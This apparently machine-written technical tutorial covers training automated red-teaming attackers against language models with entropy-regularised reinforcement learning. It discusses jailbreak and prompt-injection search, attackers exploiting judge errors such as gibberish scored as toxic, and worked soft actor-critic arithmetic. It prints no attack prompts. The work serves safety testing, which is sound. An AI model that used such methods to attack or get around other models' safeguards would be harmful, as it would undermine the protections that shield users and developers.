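# Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning for automated red-teaming and attack search

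## Searching for failures of a fixed model as a reinforcement learning problem

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before a hostile user does. People long red-teamed language models by hand, writing difficult prompts and reading the responses. Automated red-teaming uses another program to write the prompts. One approach trains that program by reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning also encourages the learner to keep its choices spread out, as measured by entropy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known method of this type, comes from continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque on a robot's joint. Much of the technical difficulty in using SAC to search for attacks arises because text is discrete.

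### Target, attacker, judge and budget

The target model is the model under test, and its weights stay fixed while the attacker learns. The attacker proposes an input x, the target responds with y, and a judge turns the pair into a score r(x, y). Training looks for an attacker policy π, a rule that gives each possible input a probability, with a high expected score:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)], where x comes from π and y is the target's response to x.

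Anything that returns a number can serve as the judge. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, give the examples of a trained classifier of offensive language and a short program that looks for social security numbers. Because the attacker learns from the judge's scores, it also learns from the judge's mistakes. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, scored responses by their similarity to reference answers from a model without safety training. They acknowledge that some of those references may be refusals, which can inflate the success rate.

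Each call to the target is a query, which costs money and takes time. The attack success rate is the share of test cases on which the judge counts an attack as successful within a stated number of queries, and it is hard to interpret without that number. An attacker whose attempts each succeed independently 5% of the time reaches about 40% after ten queries and 92% after fifty. The success rate also depends on how the attacker uses its queries. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave one untrained attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, with earlier results visible. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, especially at larger query budgets.

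### Why only scored queries remain

Attacks on image classifiers are easier to find because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. With white-box access (access to the target's architecture and weights), an attacker can compute a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise the chance of a wrong label. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this chance, and repeats.

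An attacker can't change text by arbitrarily small amounts, because a language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. The same problem arises at the output, because the target produces discrete tokens and the judge scores the finished text. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat tokens as points in a continuous space, compute the gradient there, and use it to choose promising text. This still requires white-box access, and the resulting attacks often look unlike anything a person would type.

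Black-box access removes even this option. The attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, so all it has to learn from is a list of attempts with their scores. Reinforcement learning can work with such a list because of an identity that underlies policy-gradient methods. If θ stands for the attacker's adjustable weights, then

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(x)], with both gradients taken with respect to θ.

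The right-hand side differentiates only the attacker's probabilities. The target and the judge enter only through the number r, so neither needs to be differentiable, and Perez and colleagues do not assume that either is.

In practice, attackers have different degrees of access to the target. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained at OpenAI had a limited number of black-box queries, but it often also saw the probabilities that the target gave to its tokens. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that received the target's full reasoning traces, which the company does not disclose to outside users. A success rate measured with these traces may not hold for an outside attacker who lacks them.

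### The search as a decision process

The standard formal framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it for a different kind of failure search, which used reinforcement learning to look for likely near-collisions in simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov property holds when the next state depends only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every preceding step.

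An attack fits this frame in several ways, depending on what one takes to be a single step.

| One step is | State | Action | What happens next | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a token | text written so far | next token | the token joins the text | after the last token, when the target has responded |
| a whole input | the attacker's instructions | a complete prompt | the target responds and the episode ends | at once |
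| a rewrite | current prompt and recent history | a rewriting operation | a helper model rewrites the prompt and the target responds | after each rewrite |
| a conversational turn | dialogue so far | next message | the target replies | after each turn, or only at the end |

Perez and colleagues treated each token as an action, while Mohammedalamen and colleagues treated each rewrite as one. *There are Levels to It* (2025) criticises earlier work for staying within a single message and so missing attacks that build up over a conversation. The choice of action also determines the ratio of actions to queries. With token-level actions, a forty-token prompt takes forty actions and one query. Mohammedalamen and colleagues, in their experiments, send each rewritten template with a batch of different harmful questions, so one action requires several queries.

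Rewards may be sparse (1 for a success, 0 otherwise) or dense (a graded score for every attempt). With a dense reward, the attacker can learn from failed attempts that came close, but the search can also drift towards text that merely resembles success. Mohammedalamen and colleagues name dense rewards as a main driver of success, but their results are mixed. Against Qwen3-4B, the sparse reward gave a success rate of 63.1% and the dense one 46.4%. Against Llama-3.2-1B, the dense reward gave 36.8% and the sparse one 32.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the hardest setting, where separate safeguard models screened the prompts and responses, dense rewards did better in every test.

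The attacker sees only part of the state. A chatbot may have system instructions that the attacker cannot read, or a safety filter in front of it. A Markov decision process that the agent can only partly observe is called a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent has to act on its history of observations. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a POMDP because their attacker works from an encoding of text and cannot see the models' configuration.

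Random responses further limit what the attacker can observe. The same prompt can draw a refusal on one call and a failure on the next, and the attacker never sees the distribution behind these responses. An MDP's transitions may be random, so randomness alone does not rule out an MDP, but it does make one score a weak estimate of how good an input is. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) avoids both problems by letting the search fix every random element of the simulator, so that replaying the same actions reaches the same state. Someone querying a hosted language model usually cannot rely on exact replay and has to pay for repeated queries.

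In *A Collaborative Multi-Agent Framework for Jailbreaking with RL-Based Dynamic Prompting*, Ikramullah, Lee and colleagues train an attacker with SAC and assume the Markov property. They put the dialogue history into the state and train against one target at a time. The assumption is a fair approximation for a fixed target because the target's unknown weights never change, so they are part of the unknown transition rule rather than a hidden state that shifts between episodes.

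### Actors, critics and stored attempts

The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If the target has just refused a prompt, an attacker policy might give one rewriting operation a probability of 60% and four others 10% each. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end of the episode, and a certain rewrite leads to success 30% of the time, its Q-value is 0.3 without discounting.

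An actor-critic method trains two networks, or two parts of one network. The actor holds the policy and chooses each action, such as the next rewrite, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Some critics estimate a Q-value for each action, while others estimate a single value for the state, such as a half-written question that the target hasn't seen yet.

On-policy learning uses only data from the current policy. An on-policy attacker might send 1,000 prompts, update on their scores, discard them and send 1,000 more. It discards them because the policy-gradient identity averages over inputs from the current policy π, and the old prompts came from a different π. Off-policy learning can use data from earlier policies or from elsewhere, such as a log of attacks by human testers. A Q-value makes this possible because the reward and next state that follow an action do not depend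 on who chose it. The attacker stores past attempts in a replay buffer, so it can still use a success from the first hour of training in an update in the tenth.

### From advantage actor-critic to group-relative methods

Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind and New York University, were among the first to train a language model by reinforcement learning to attack another. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and they used a smaller classifier to detect offensive replies. As a baseline, they sampled half a million questions from an attacker without this training. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

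Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method that raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Here the critic predicted the final reward at every token. They expected the attacker to collapse onto one high-scoring question, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the next-token probabilities of the model they had started from. At a penalty weight of 0.4, 13.9% of replies were offensive, and the questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. At 0.3, 42.3% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word, and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 60.5% to 23.3%. The second attacker does very well on queries per failure, at about 2.4, but many of those failures are nearly the same.

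Later work mostly switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO collects a batch of attempts from the current policy, makes several small updates using that batch, and then discards it. It clips the gain from changing any action's probability too far in one round, which keeps a batch that scored well by chance from damaging the policy.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) trains its attackers with PPO and explains why the collapse persists under a new algorithm. If two inputs earn the same score, a policy that always picks one has the same expected reward as a policy that alternates between them, so the objective does not favour variety. Once training has found a few effective inputs, it reinforces them.

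More recently, researchers have used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same instruction and scores each one against the group average. This average replaces the critic's prediction, so researchers don't have to train a critic for a large model.

Developers now use trained attackers on their own products. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red at OpenAI to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In each round, GPT-Red tries drafts on the target, submits a final attack, and earns a reward if the attack is valid and works. In tests against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded more often than human red-teamers had. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model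 in the same scenarios was below 4%. OpenAI measured this rate itself, using the attacker whose attacks it had trained the model on, so the rate is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists other attackers.

GPT-Red was trained to attack models that were learning at the same time, so its targets were not fixed. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers alone, with the target held fixed. Those attackers did well mainly against the model they had trained on and were more likely to repeat one strategy. Both results count against the fixed-target set-up, whatever the learning algorithm.

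### The appeal of off-policy, maximum-entropy methods

Ikramullah and colleagues say they chose SAC partly to save queries, since on-policy training discards past attempts and must make new ones. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise PPO because it does not naturally support replay, and add that replay guards against forgetting.

Rare rewards strengthen the case for a replay buffer, which lets the attacker train on its few successes repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of success, a batch of 100 fresh attempts contains no successes more than a third of the time. With a sparse reward, the attacker learns almost nothing from such a batch about what works. Ikramullah and colleagues also group stored attempts by reward and sample evenly from each group, so that training continues to include the rare good ones.

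In theory, the entropy term helps with the other complaint, that the search collapses onto a single pattern, because it rewards spread-out choices. Yun and colleagues argue that red-teaming should sample broadly among harmful prompts instead of seeking only the highest score, since repairing a model requires many different failures.

These claims are inferred from how the algorithms work, and direct tests of SAC as an attacker are few and small. Yun and colleagues used trajectory balance, a different off-policy method that trains a generator to produce sequences with probability proportional to a positive score. They found that replay widened the range of attacks but that the attacker still favoured the easy ones. To counter this, they periodically fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks already found, and emptied the replay buffer each time because the stored rewards came from the previous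 version of the target.

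## What adding entropy to the objective changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not favour variety, so an attacker trained with it tends to settle on a few effective inputs. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective so that the best policy spreads probability across a range of choices.

### The objective and its one-step solution

The maximum-entropy objective adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step, multiplied by an entropy coefficient α:

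maximise over π: E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)))], where H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A choice made with certainty has an entropy of zero, and a choice among n equally likely options has an entropy of log n, which is about 1.39 nats when n is four. The coefficient α, which many papers call the temperature, sets how much reward one nat is worth.

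The effect is easiest to see when an episode has only one step. The Q-value Q(a) is then just the expected reward of action a, and the learner maximises

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π).

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the best policy by comparing π with a candidate B:

B(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

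The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖B) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/B(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting the formula for B gives

KL(π‖B) = −H(π) − Σₐ π(a) Q(a)/α + log Z.

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π‖B).

α log Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals B. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn token scores into probabilities.

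Under this policy, action a is exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/α) times as likely as action b. In a one-step problem, adding the same amount to every reward leaves this ratio unchanged, but multiplying every reward by the same factor changes it. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) drops α, since dividing the rewards by α has the same effect. A value of α therefore means little without the scale of the judge's scores. At α = 0.1, an attack that scores 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely as one that scores 0.8. If the judge marks the same attacks 9 and 8 out of 10, the ratio rises to about 22,000, and the policy almost never picks the lower-scoring attack.

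### Coverage gained and reward lost

Suppose an attacker can choose among four kinds of attack, which succeed against the target 90%, 80%, 80% and 10% of the time. The table gives the best policy at several values of α.

| Entropy coefficient | 90% kind | First 80% kind | Second 80% kind | 10% kind | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
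| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.0002 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.39 |

Without entropy, 100 attempts produce about 90 successes, all of one kind. At α = 0.1 they produce about 86, including 34 from the two 80% kinds that the greedy attacker never tries. For someone who wants to repair the target, finding two more weaknesses is worth losing four successes. But the attacker tries the 10% kind only about once in 5,200 attempts, so it would probably miss that weakness.

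At α = 0.5, the attacker tries the 10% kind about seven times in 100, and the total falls to about 79 successes. Those seven attempts account for half of the loss and produce less than one success on average. This is an inefficient way to find rare weaknesses, because the exponential rule gives low-reward attacks probability based only on their reward, whether or not anyone has already found them.

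The example also assumes that the attacker knows all four success rates. A real attacker has to estimate them from its own attempts, and early bad luck can make a good attack look poor. Entropy also helps with this, because it keeps the attacker trying that attack long enough to correct the estimate. However, in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an entropy bonus lowered attack success by about ten percentage points while modestly increasing the variety of attacks.

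### Soft values over several steps

The maximum J = α log Z from the one-step problem has a use of its own. It gives the value of being in a state when the agent will act on the best maximum-entropy policy from then on. This is the soft value:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

In the example, the soft value at α = 0.1 is 0.955, the sum of 0.857 in average reward and 0.1 × 0.977 for entropy. At α = 0.5 it is 1.42, although no attack can earn more than 1, so a soft value is not a probability of success. With n actions, the soft value lies between the highest Q-value and that Q-value plus α log n, so it approaches the highest Q-value as α approaches zero.

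In a longer episode, the Q-value of an action has to include what follows. The soft Bellman equation defines it as the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γ V(s′)].

This soft Q-value includes the entropy of all later steps but not that of the current step, which is the same whichever action the agent takes. The soft value V(s) adds the current step's entropy.

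The two equations define Q and V in terms of each other, so a learner can start with any bounded guess for Q, compute V from it, use V to compute a new Q, and repeat. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) proves that this process converges to the optimal soft values under mild conditions. The paper deals with continuous actions, where the sum becomes an integral that can only be approximated by sampling. With a short list of actions, the sum can be computed exactly. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2019) uses this discrete form for a simulated checkpoint guard that has three actions, such as giving a hand signal or using a loudspeaker.

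### Four meanings of entropy regularisation

Researchers use the term "entropy-regularised reinforcement learning" for at least four different changes to the objective, and a result about one may not hold for another.

| Form | What the learner maximises | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the value function | reward plus entropy, now and at all later steps | actions that keep many good options open |
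| Entropy bonus in the policy loss | expected future reward plus entropy at the current step | a spread of choices now |
| Penalty for leaving a reference model | reward minus divergence from a fixed language model | successful text that the fixed model might also write |
| Entropy of finished prompts | reward plus the entropy of the distribution over complete prompts | many different complete prompts |

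Maximum-entropy learning proper includes entropy in the value function. Suppose an attacker can open a conversation in two ways. After a narrow opening, one follow-up succeeds 90% of the time and three others never do. After a broad opening, all four follow-ups succeed 80% of the time. At α = 0.1 and without discounting, the narrow opening has a soft value of 0.90 and the broad one 0.94, because its four equally good follow-ups add 0.1 × log 4 to the 0.80 success rate. The attacker therefore picks the broad opening about 60% of the time.

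If the entropy bonus is instead added only to the policy loss, which training minimises when it updates the actor, the critic estimates reward alone. The two openings are then worth 0.90 and 0.80, and the same attacker picks the narrow one about 73% of the time. The attacker still varies its choices at each step but gets no credit for reaching a position with more options.

The policy-loss bonus is the older and simpler method. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) traces it to Williams and Peng in 1991, who wanted more exploration. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the update for the actor is

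∇ log π(a | s) · (R − V(s)) + β ∇H(π(· | s)),

where R is the estimated return, V(s) is the critic's prediction without entropy, and β is the weight on the bonus. The stated purpose is to stop the policy from settling too early on one poor choice.

The evidence that entropy in the value function works better is weak. Schulman and colleagues compared the two forms on Atari games, using an advantage actor-critic learner, and found that including entropy in the returns did as well or possibly better. They ran three random seeds and used settings tuned for the simpler method, which may have worsened the results for entropy in the returns.

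When an episode can end early, an agent rewarded for entropy can earn more by delaying the end, because it collects entropy only while the episode continues. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this with a chain of five positions, where the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the last one. With α fixed at 0.2, random movement earns about 0.14 per step in entropy, which turns the loss into a gain of 0.09, and soft actor-critic hardly ever reached the end. It learned to do so when α could adjust during training, but more slowly than two modified versions. One removed entropy from the value function but kept it in the policy loss, and the other subtracted a running average from the entropy reward.

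The problem also appeared in a simulated walking task, where the robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting entropy reward until time ran out. Yu and colleagues found that removing entropy from the value function gave similar or better results across their continuous-control tasks. They conclude that the drawback of the full maximum-entropy objective is easy to overlook, not that the objective is unnecessary.

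These tests didn't include attack search, but the same arithmetic applies to an attacker whose episode ends at the first success. With five equally likely rewriting operations and α = 0.1, each rewrite earns an entropy bonus of about 0.16. Ten rewrites earn 1.6, which is more than the reward of 1 for a success, so the attacker would have an incentive to delay success and use more queries. With discrete actions, entropy can't be negative, so the distortion always favours longer episodes. It disappears when all episodes have the same length, such as when each is a single attempt.

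### Divergence from a reference model

Perez and colleagues penalised their attacker for drifting away from the model it had started from. Developers usually write such a penalty as α KL(π‖ρ), where ρ stands for the probabilities of this frozen reference model. The penalty contains an entropy bonus, as one can see by splitting the logarithm in the definition:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log π(a) − Σₐ π(a) log ρ(a) = −H(π) + H(π, ρ).

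The second term, H(π, ρ) = −Σₐ π(a) log ρ(a), is the cross-entropy, which is large when the attacker often chooses text that has low probability under the reference model. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so penalising it encourages the attacker to spread its choices and discourages it from choosing text that is unlikely under the reference model.

The one-step derivation works as before, except that the reference probability now multiplies the exponential, so the best policy is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/α). If the reference model is uniform over n actions, the cross-entropy is always log n, and the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus minus a constant.

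The entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ only by a constant at each step, but that constant can matter when episodes vary in length. Schulman and colleagues tested soft Q-learning with each of them on Atari games. The entropy bonus did slightly better than standard Q-learning, and the KL penalty did worse. They suspect that the bonus helped because a small positive reward per step encourages longer games. If so, the gain is a side effect of the distortion that Yu and colleagues describe.

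### Entropy over finished prompts

Red-teaming usually aims for a varied set of complete prompts, which is not always the same as varied choices at each step. The two are equivalent when each action adds a token and there is no discounting, because the entropy of the finished prompt then equals the sum of the average entropies at each token. In that case, a learner with entropy in its value function also maximises entropy over whole prompts. Its best policy produces each prompt x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/α), which an entropy bonus in the policy loss alone does not guarantee.

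When the actions are rewriting operations, the entropy of the choice of operation is no longer a good measure of the variety of the resulting prompts. Two operations may lead to the same prompt, and a helper model can turn one operation into many different prompts.

Trajectory balance works directly on finished prompts, and researchers have used it with different target distributions. Yun and colleagues include a reference model, which makes the target proportional to ρ(x) exp(r(x)/β), where β plays the role of α. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) makes the probability proportional to the reward itself, which gives 0.35, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.04 in the four-attack example. The two rules differ most for prompts with zero reward, which get no probability under the proportional rule but keep a positive weight under the exponential rule, and these failing prompts vastly outnumber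 the successful ones.

High entropy over prompts doesn't guarantee different kinds of attack. A thousand equally likely paraphrases of one trick have an entropy of 6.9 nats, while seven equally likely tricks with one wording each have only 1.9.

### Whether a reference model holds an attacker back

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker should keep the entropy part of the KL penalty and drop the cross-entropy part. They train a language model to write prompt injections against defended targets, where nearly every early attempt fails. Standard group-relative training then reinforces the few prompts that happened to work, entropy collapses, and the attacker stops exploring. The KL penalty pushes entropy up, but its cross-entropy part also pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model with no knowledge of effective attacks. That pull is useful for training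 a helpful assistant, which developers want to keep close to a well-behaved model, but an attacker may have to move far from where it began.

The four-attack example shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose the reference model uses the 90% kind 1% of the time, each of the two 80% kinds 49%, and the 10% kind 1%. At α = 0.1, the best policy with a plain entropy bonus uses the 90% kind 58% of the time. With the KL penalty instead, that share falls to 2.7%, and the average reward drops from 0.86 to 0.80.

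Yin and colleagues acknowledge that without the reference, the entropy bonus dominates early in training, when successes are rare and the reward gives the attacker little direction. The attacker then picks tokens more and more at random until its prompts become incoherent. PISmith therefore switches the bonus off whenever entropy is above a cap. Yin and colleagues suggest a cap of 0.5, which in nats is roughly the entropy of an 80/20 choice between two tokens. Below the cap, the weight on the bonus is up to 0.01 when successes are rare and falls to 0.001 as they become common.

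PISmith outperformed standard group-relative training, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cross-entropy part, because PISmith also gives extra weight to rare successes and adjusts the entropy bonus during training. Its attacker starts from a model that already writes fluent text, so dropping the penalty does not remove all of the reference model's influence.

Yun and colleagues instead keep the KL penalty so that prompts stay natural and comprehensible. A simple calculation supports this choice. At α = 0.1, a plain entropy objective over whole prompts makes a prompt with reward 1 about 22,000 times as likely as one with reward 0. Among random strings of tokens, working attacks are surely far rarer than one in 22,000, so even the optimal policy would produce mostly nonsense. A reference model removes most of that nonsense before the reward is applied.

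The judge can make matters worse by rewarding gibberish. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers give some gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough to draw an attacker towards it. A KL penalty counters this, but it depends only on how unlikely the text is under the reference model, so it penalises a new kind of attack as much as equally unlikely gibberish. If the 90% kind in the example were a meaningless string that the judge mistakenly scored 0.9, the penalty would hold it to the same 2.7%.

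Kwon and colleagues object that a KL-style term distorts the distribution they want, because it favours whatever the reference model already tends to write. Instead, they use the reference model only as a fluency filter. The filter finds the least likely tokens in each prompt and averages their log-probabilities. If the average falls below a threshold, the prompt gets no reward; otherwise its reward is unchanged. An unusual attack can keep its full reward as long as it contains no very improbable stretch of text, but the filter would still reject attacks that work by looking like nonsense.

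Part of the disagreement probably comes from the different rewards. PISmith rewards its attacker only when the target carries out the planted instruction, which gibberish will seldom achieve. Yun et al. and Kwon et al. use toxicity classifiers, which can partly reward text that achieves nothing. The case for some check on fluency is therefore stronger when the judge is weaker.

Standard soft actor-critic has no reference model, and its entropy term favours no action over another. This does little harm when the actions are a few rewriting operations and a helper model writes the text, but when the actions are tokens, the attacker needs something else to keep its text fluent.

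## Soft actor-critic with discrete actions

Standard soft actor-critic outputs continuous actions, such as torques, and its actor learns from how the critic's estimate changes when an action changes slightly. It therefore cannot choose among rewriting operations, because one operation cannot be changed slightly into another. A version for discrete actions has existed since 2019, but it has often performed poorly on standard tests, and researchers disagree about why.

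### The continuous algorithm

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced the algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic*. Later that year, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, they removed the separate state-value network and made the entropy coefficient α adjust automatically.

Both versions approximate soft policy iteration, a procedure that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Evaluation uses the soft value of the policy as it stands:

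V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)], where a comes from π.

The average of −log π is the entropy, so this is the expected Q-value plus an entropy bonus. It equals the earlier formula, α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α), when π is the softmax policy, and is lower for any other policy. The improvement step then moves π towards the softmax of Q/α by reducing the KL divergence between them. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating the two steps converges to the best policy in the permitted class, provided the learner keeps an exact table of Q-values and the number of actions is finite. The theory therefore covers a short list of actions, and only the practical algorithm, which replaces the table with neural networks, depends on continuous actions.

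With continuous actions, the soft actor-critic actor takes a state and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution for each dimension of the action. The agent draws noise ε from a standard Gaussian, takes the action a = μ + σε, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer.

To train the critics, the learner draws stored steps from the buffer and computes a learning target for each:

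y = r + γ [min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)].

Each critic then reduces its squared error, ½(Q(s, a) − y)². The next action a′ comes from the current policy rather than the buffer, so old steps remain usable after the policy changes.

The actor is trained to favour actions with high estimated values, but some of those values are overestimates. The algorithm therefore trains two critics separately and takes the smaller value, because both are less likely to overestimate the same action. The bars over Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ mark delayed critics, whose weights are slowly updated moving averages of the critics' weights. Without them, every update to a critic would immediately shift the target it is trained to match.

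The actor minimises α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a). It samples actions using the reparameterisation trick, a = μ + σε, so it can differentiate the critic's estimate with respect to μ and σ. Suppose μ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and ε is 1.5, so the action is 0.35. If the critic's estimate rises by 2 per unit increase in the action at that point, raising μ by 0.01 raises the estimate by about 0.02. The actor can therefore compute which way to adjust μ and σ from a single sample. The policy-gradient identity behind PPO uses only each sample's score, not this slope, so its gradient estimates are usually noisier. The environment doesn't have to be differentiable, because the slope comes from the critic.

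Finally, the learner adjusts α so that the policy's average entropy approaches a desired entropy H̄. It minimises

J(α) = E[−α (log π(a | s) + H̄)] = α (H(π) − H̄).

The derivative of this loss with respect to α is H(π) − H̄, so minimising the loss lowers α when the policy's entropy is above the target, which gives reward more weight, and raises α when entropy is below it. Haarnoja and colleagues report that this largely removes the need to tune α for each task.

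*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes each pass through the training loop as one step in the environment followed by a chosen number of updates from the replay buffer. For an attacker that pays for queries, the updates take computing time but no further queries.

### The changes for discrete actions

Christodoulou (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*, points out that the three losses hold unchanged for discrete actions, but the learner computes them differently.

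In the discrete version, the critic takes only the state and returns a Q-value for every action at once, whereas the continuous critic takes a state and an action and returns a single Q-value. The actor ends in a softmax layer that outputs the probability of each action instead of a mean and standard deviation, so it can represent any distribution over the available actions, including one with several peaks.

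With all the probabilities and Q-values available, the learner can replace sampled estimates with exact sums over actions:

- soft value: V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)]
- policy loss: J(π) = Σₐ π(a | s) [α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a)]
- entropy-coefficient loss: J(α) = Σₐ π(a | s) [−α (log π(a | s) + H̄)]

The policy loss needs no reparameterisation because the probabilities in the sum vary smoothly with the actor's weights. The exact sums also remove the noise from sampling actions, though not the noise from a target model that answers the same prompt differently each time.

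In principle, a discrete learner could do without the actor, since it can compute the softmax of the Q-values exactly. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason to keep it. When α changes abruptly, a softmax policy changes at once, and so do the critic's targets. An actor network takes time to adjust, so the targets change more gradually. In the game Seaquest, the reward of a learner without an actor fell to zero when the researchers lowered its target entropy.

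### One update with five rewriting operations

Suppose an attacker has five rewriting operations and is trained with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The critics are tables instead of networks, to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The attacker draws a stored step in which it applied operation 2 to a prompt, received a score of 0.1 from the judge and moved to a new prompt.

At the new prompt, the current policy gives the five operations probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The delayed critics return these values:

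- delayed critic 1: 0.60, 0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10
- delayed critic 2: 0.50, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10
- smaller of the two: 0.50, 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10

The average of the smaller values under the policy is 0.40. The policy's entropy is 1.418 nats, which adds 0.142, so the soft value of the new prompt is 0.542. The learning target for operation 2 at the old prompt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.542 = 0.588.

The two critics estimate 0.40 and 0.50 for that operation, and a step size of 0.5 moves each halfway to the target, to 0.494 and 0.544. The actor update then uses the smaller of the two critics' values for each operation at the old prompt. Minimising the policy loss raises the probability of operations for which Q − α log π is above its average under the policy, here 0.436, and lowers the rest. The last column assumes a step size of 5 on the scores that feed the softmax.

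| Operation | Probability before | Q-value | Q − α log π | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.392 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.494 | 0.655 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.430 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.330 | 0.095 |

Operations 3 and 4 have the same Q-value, but only operation 3 loses probability, because it started with twice as much and the entropy term pulls actions with equal Q-values towards equal probabilities. If the Q-values stayed fixed, repeated updates at α = 0.1 would bring operation 2's probability to 79%.

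α doesn't stay at 0.1, however. The updated policy has an entropy of 1.482 nats. Christodoulou's setting for the desired entropy is 98% of the maximum, which for five actions is 0.98 × log 5 = 1.577. The policy falls short by 0.095, so a step size of 0.1 raises α to 0.1095. Finally, the delayed critics move slightly towards the critics. With a weight of 0.01, a delayed value of 0.400 for operation 2 becomes 0.401.

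### Setting the desired entropy

Continuous SAC usually sets the desired entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, which gives −1 for a one-dimensional action. The value can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, so an entropy of −1 corresponds to a width of about 0.37, or about a fifth of the range if actions run from −1 to 1.

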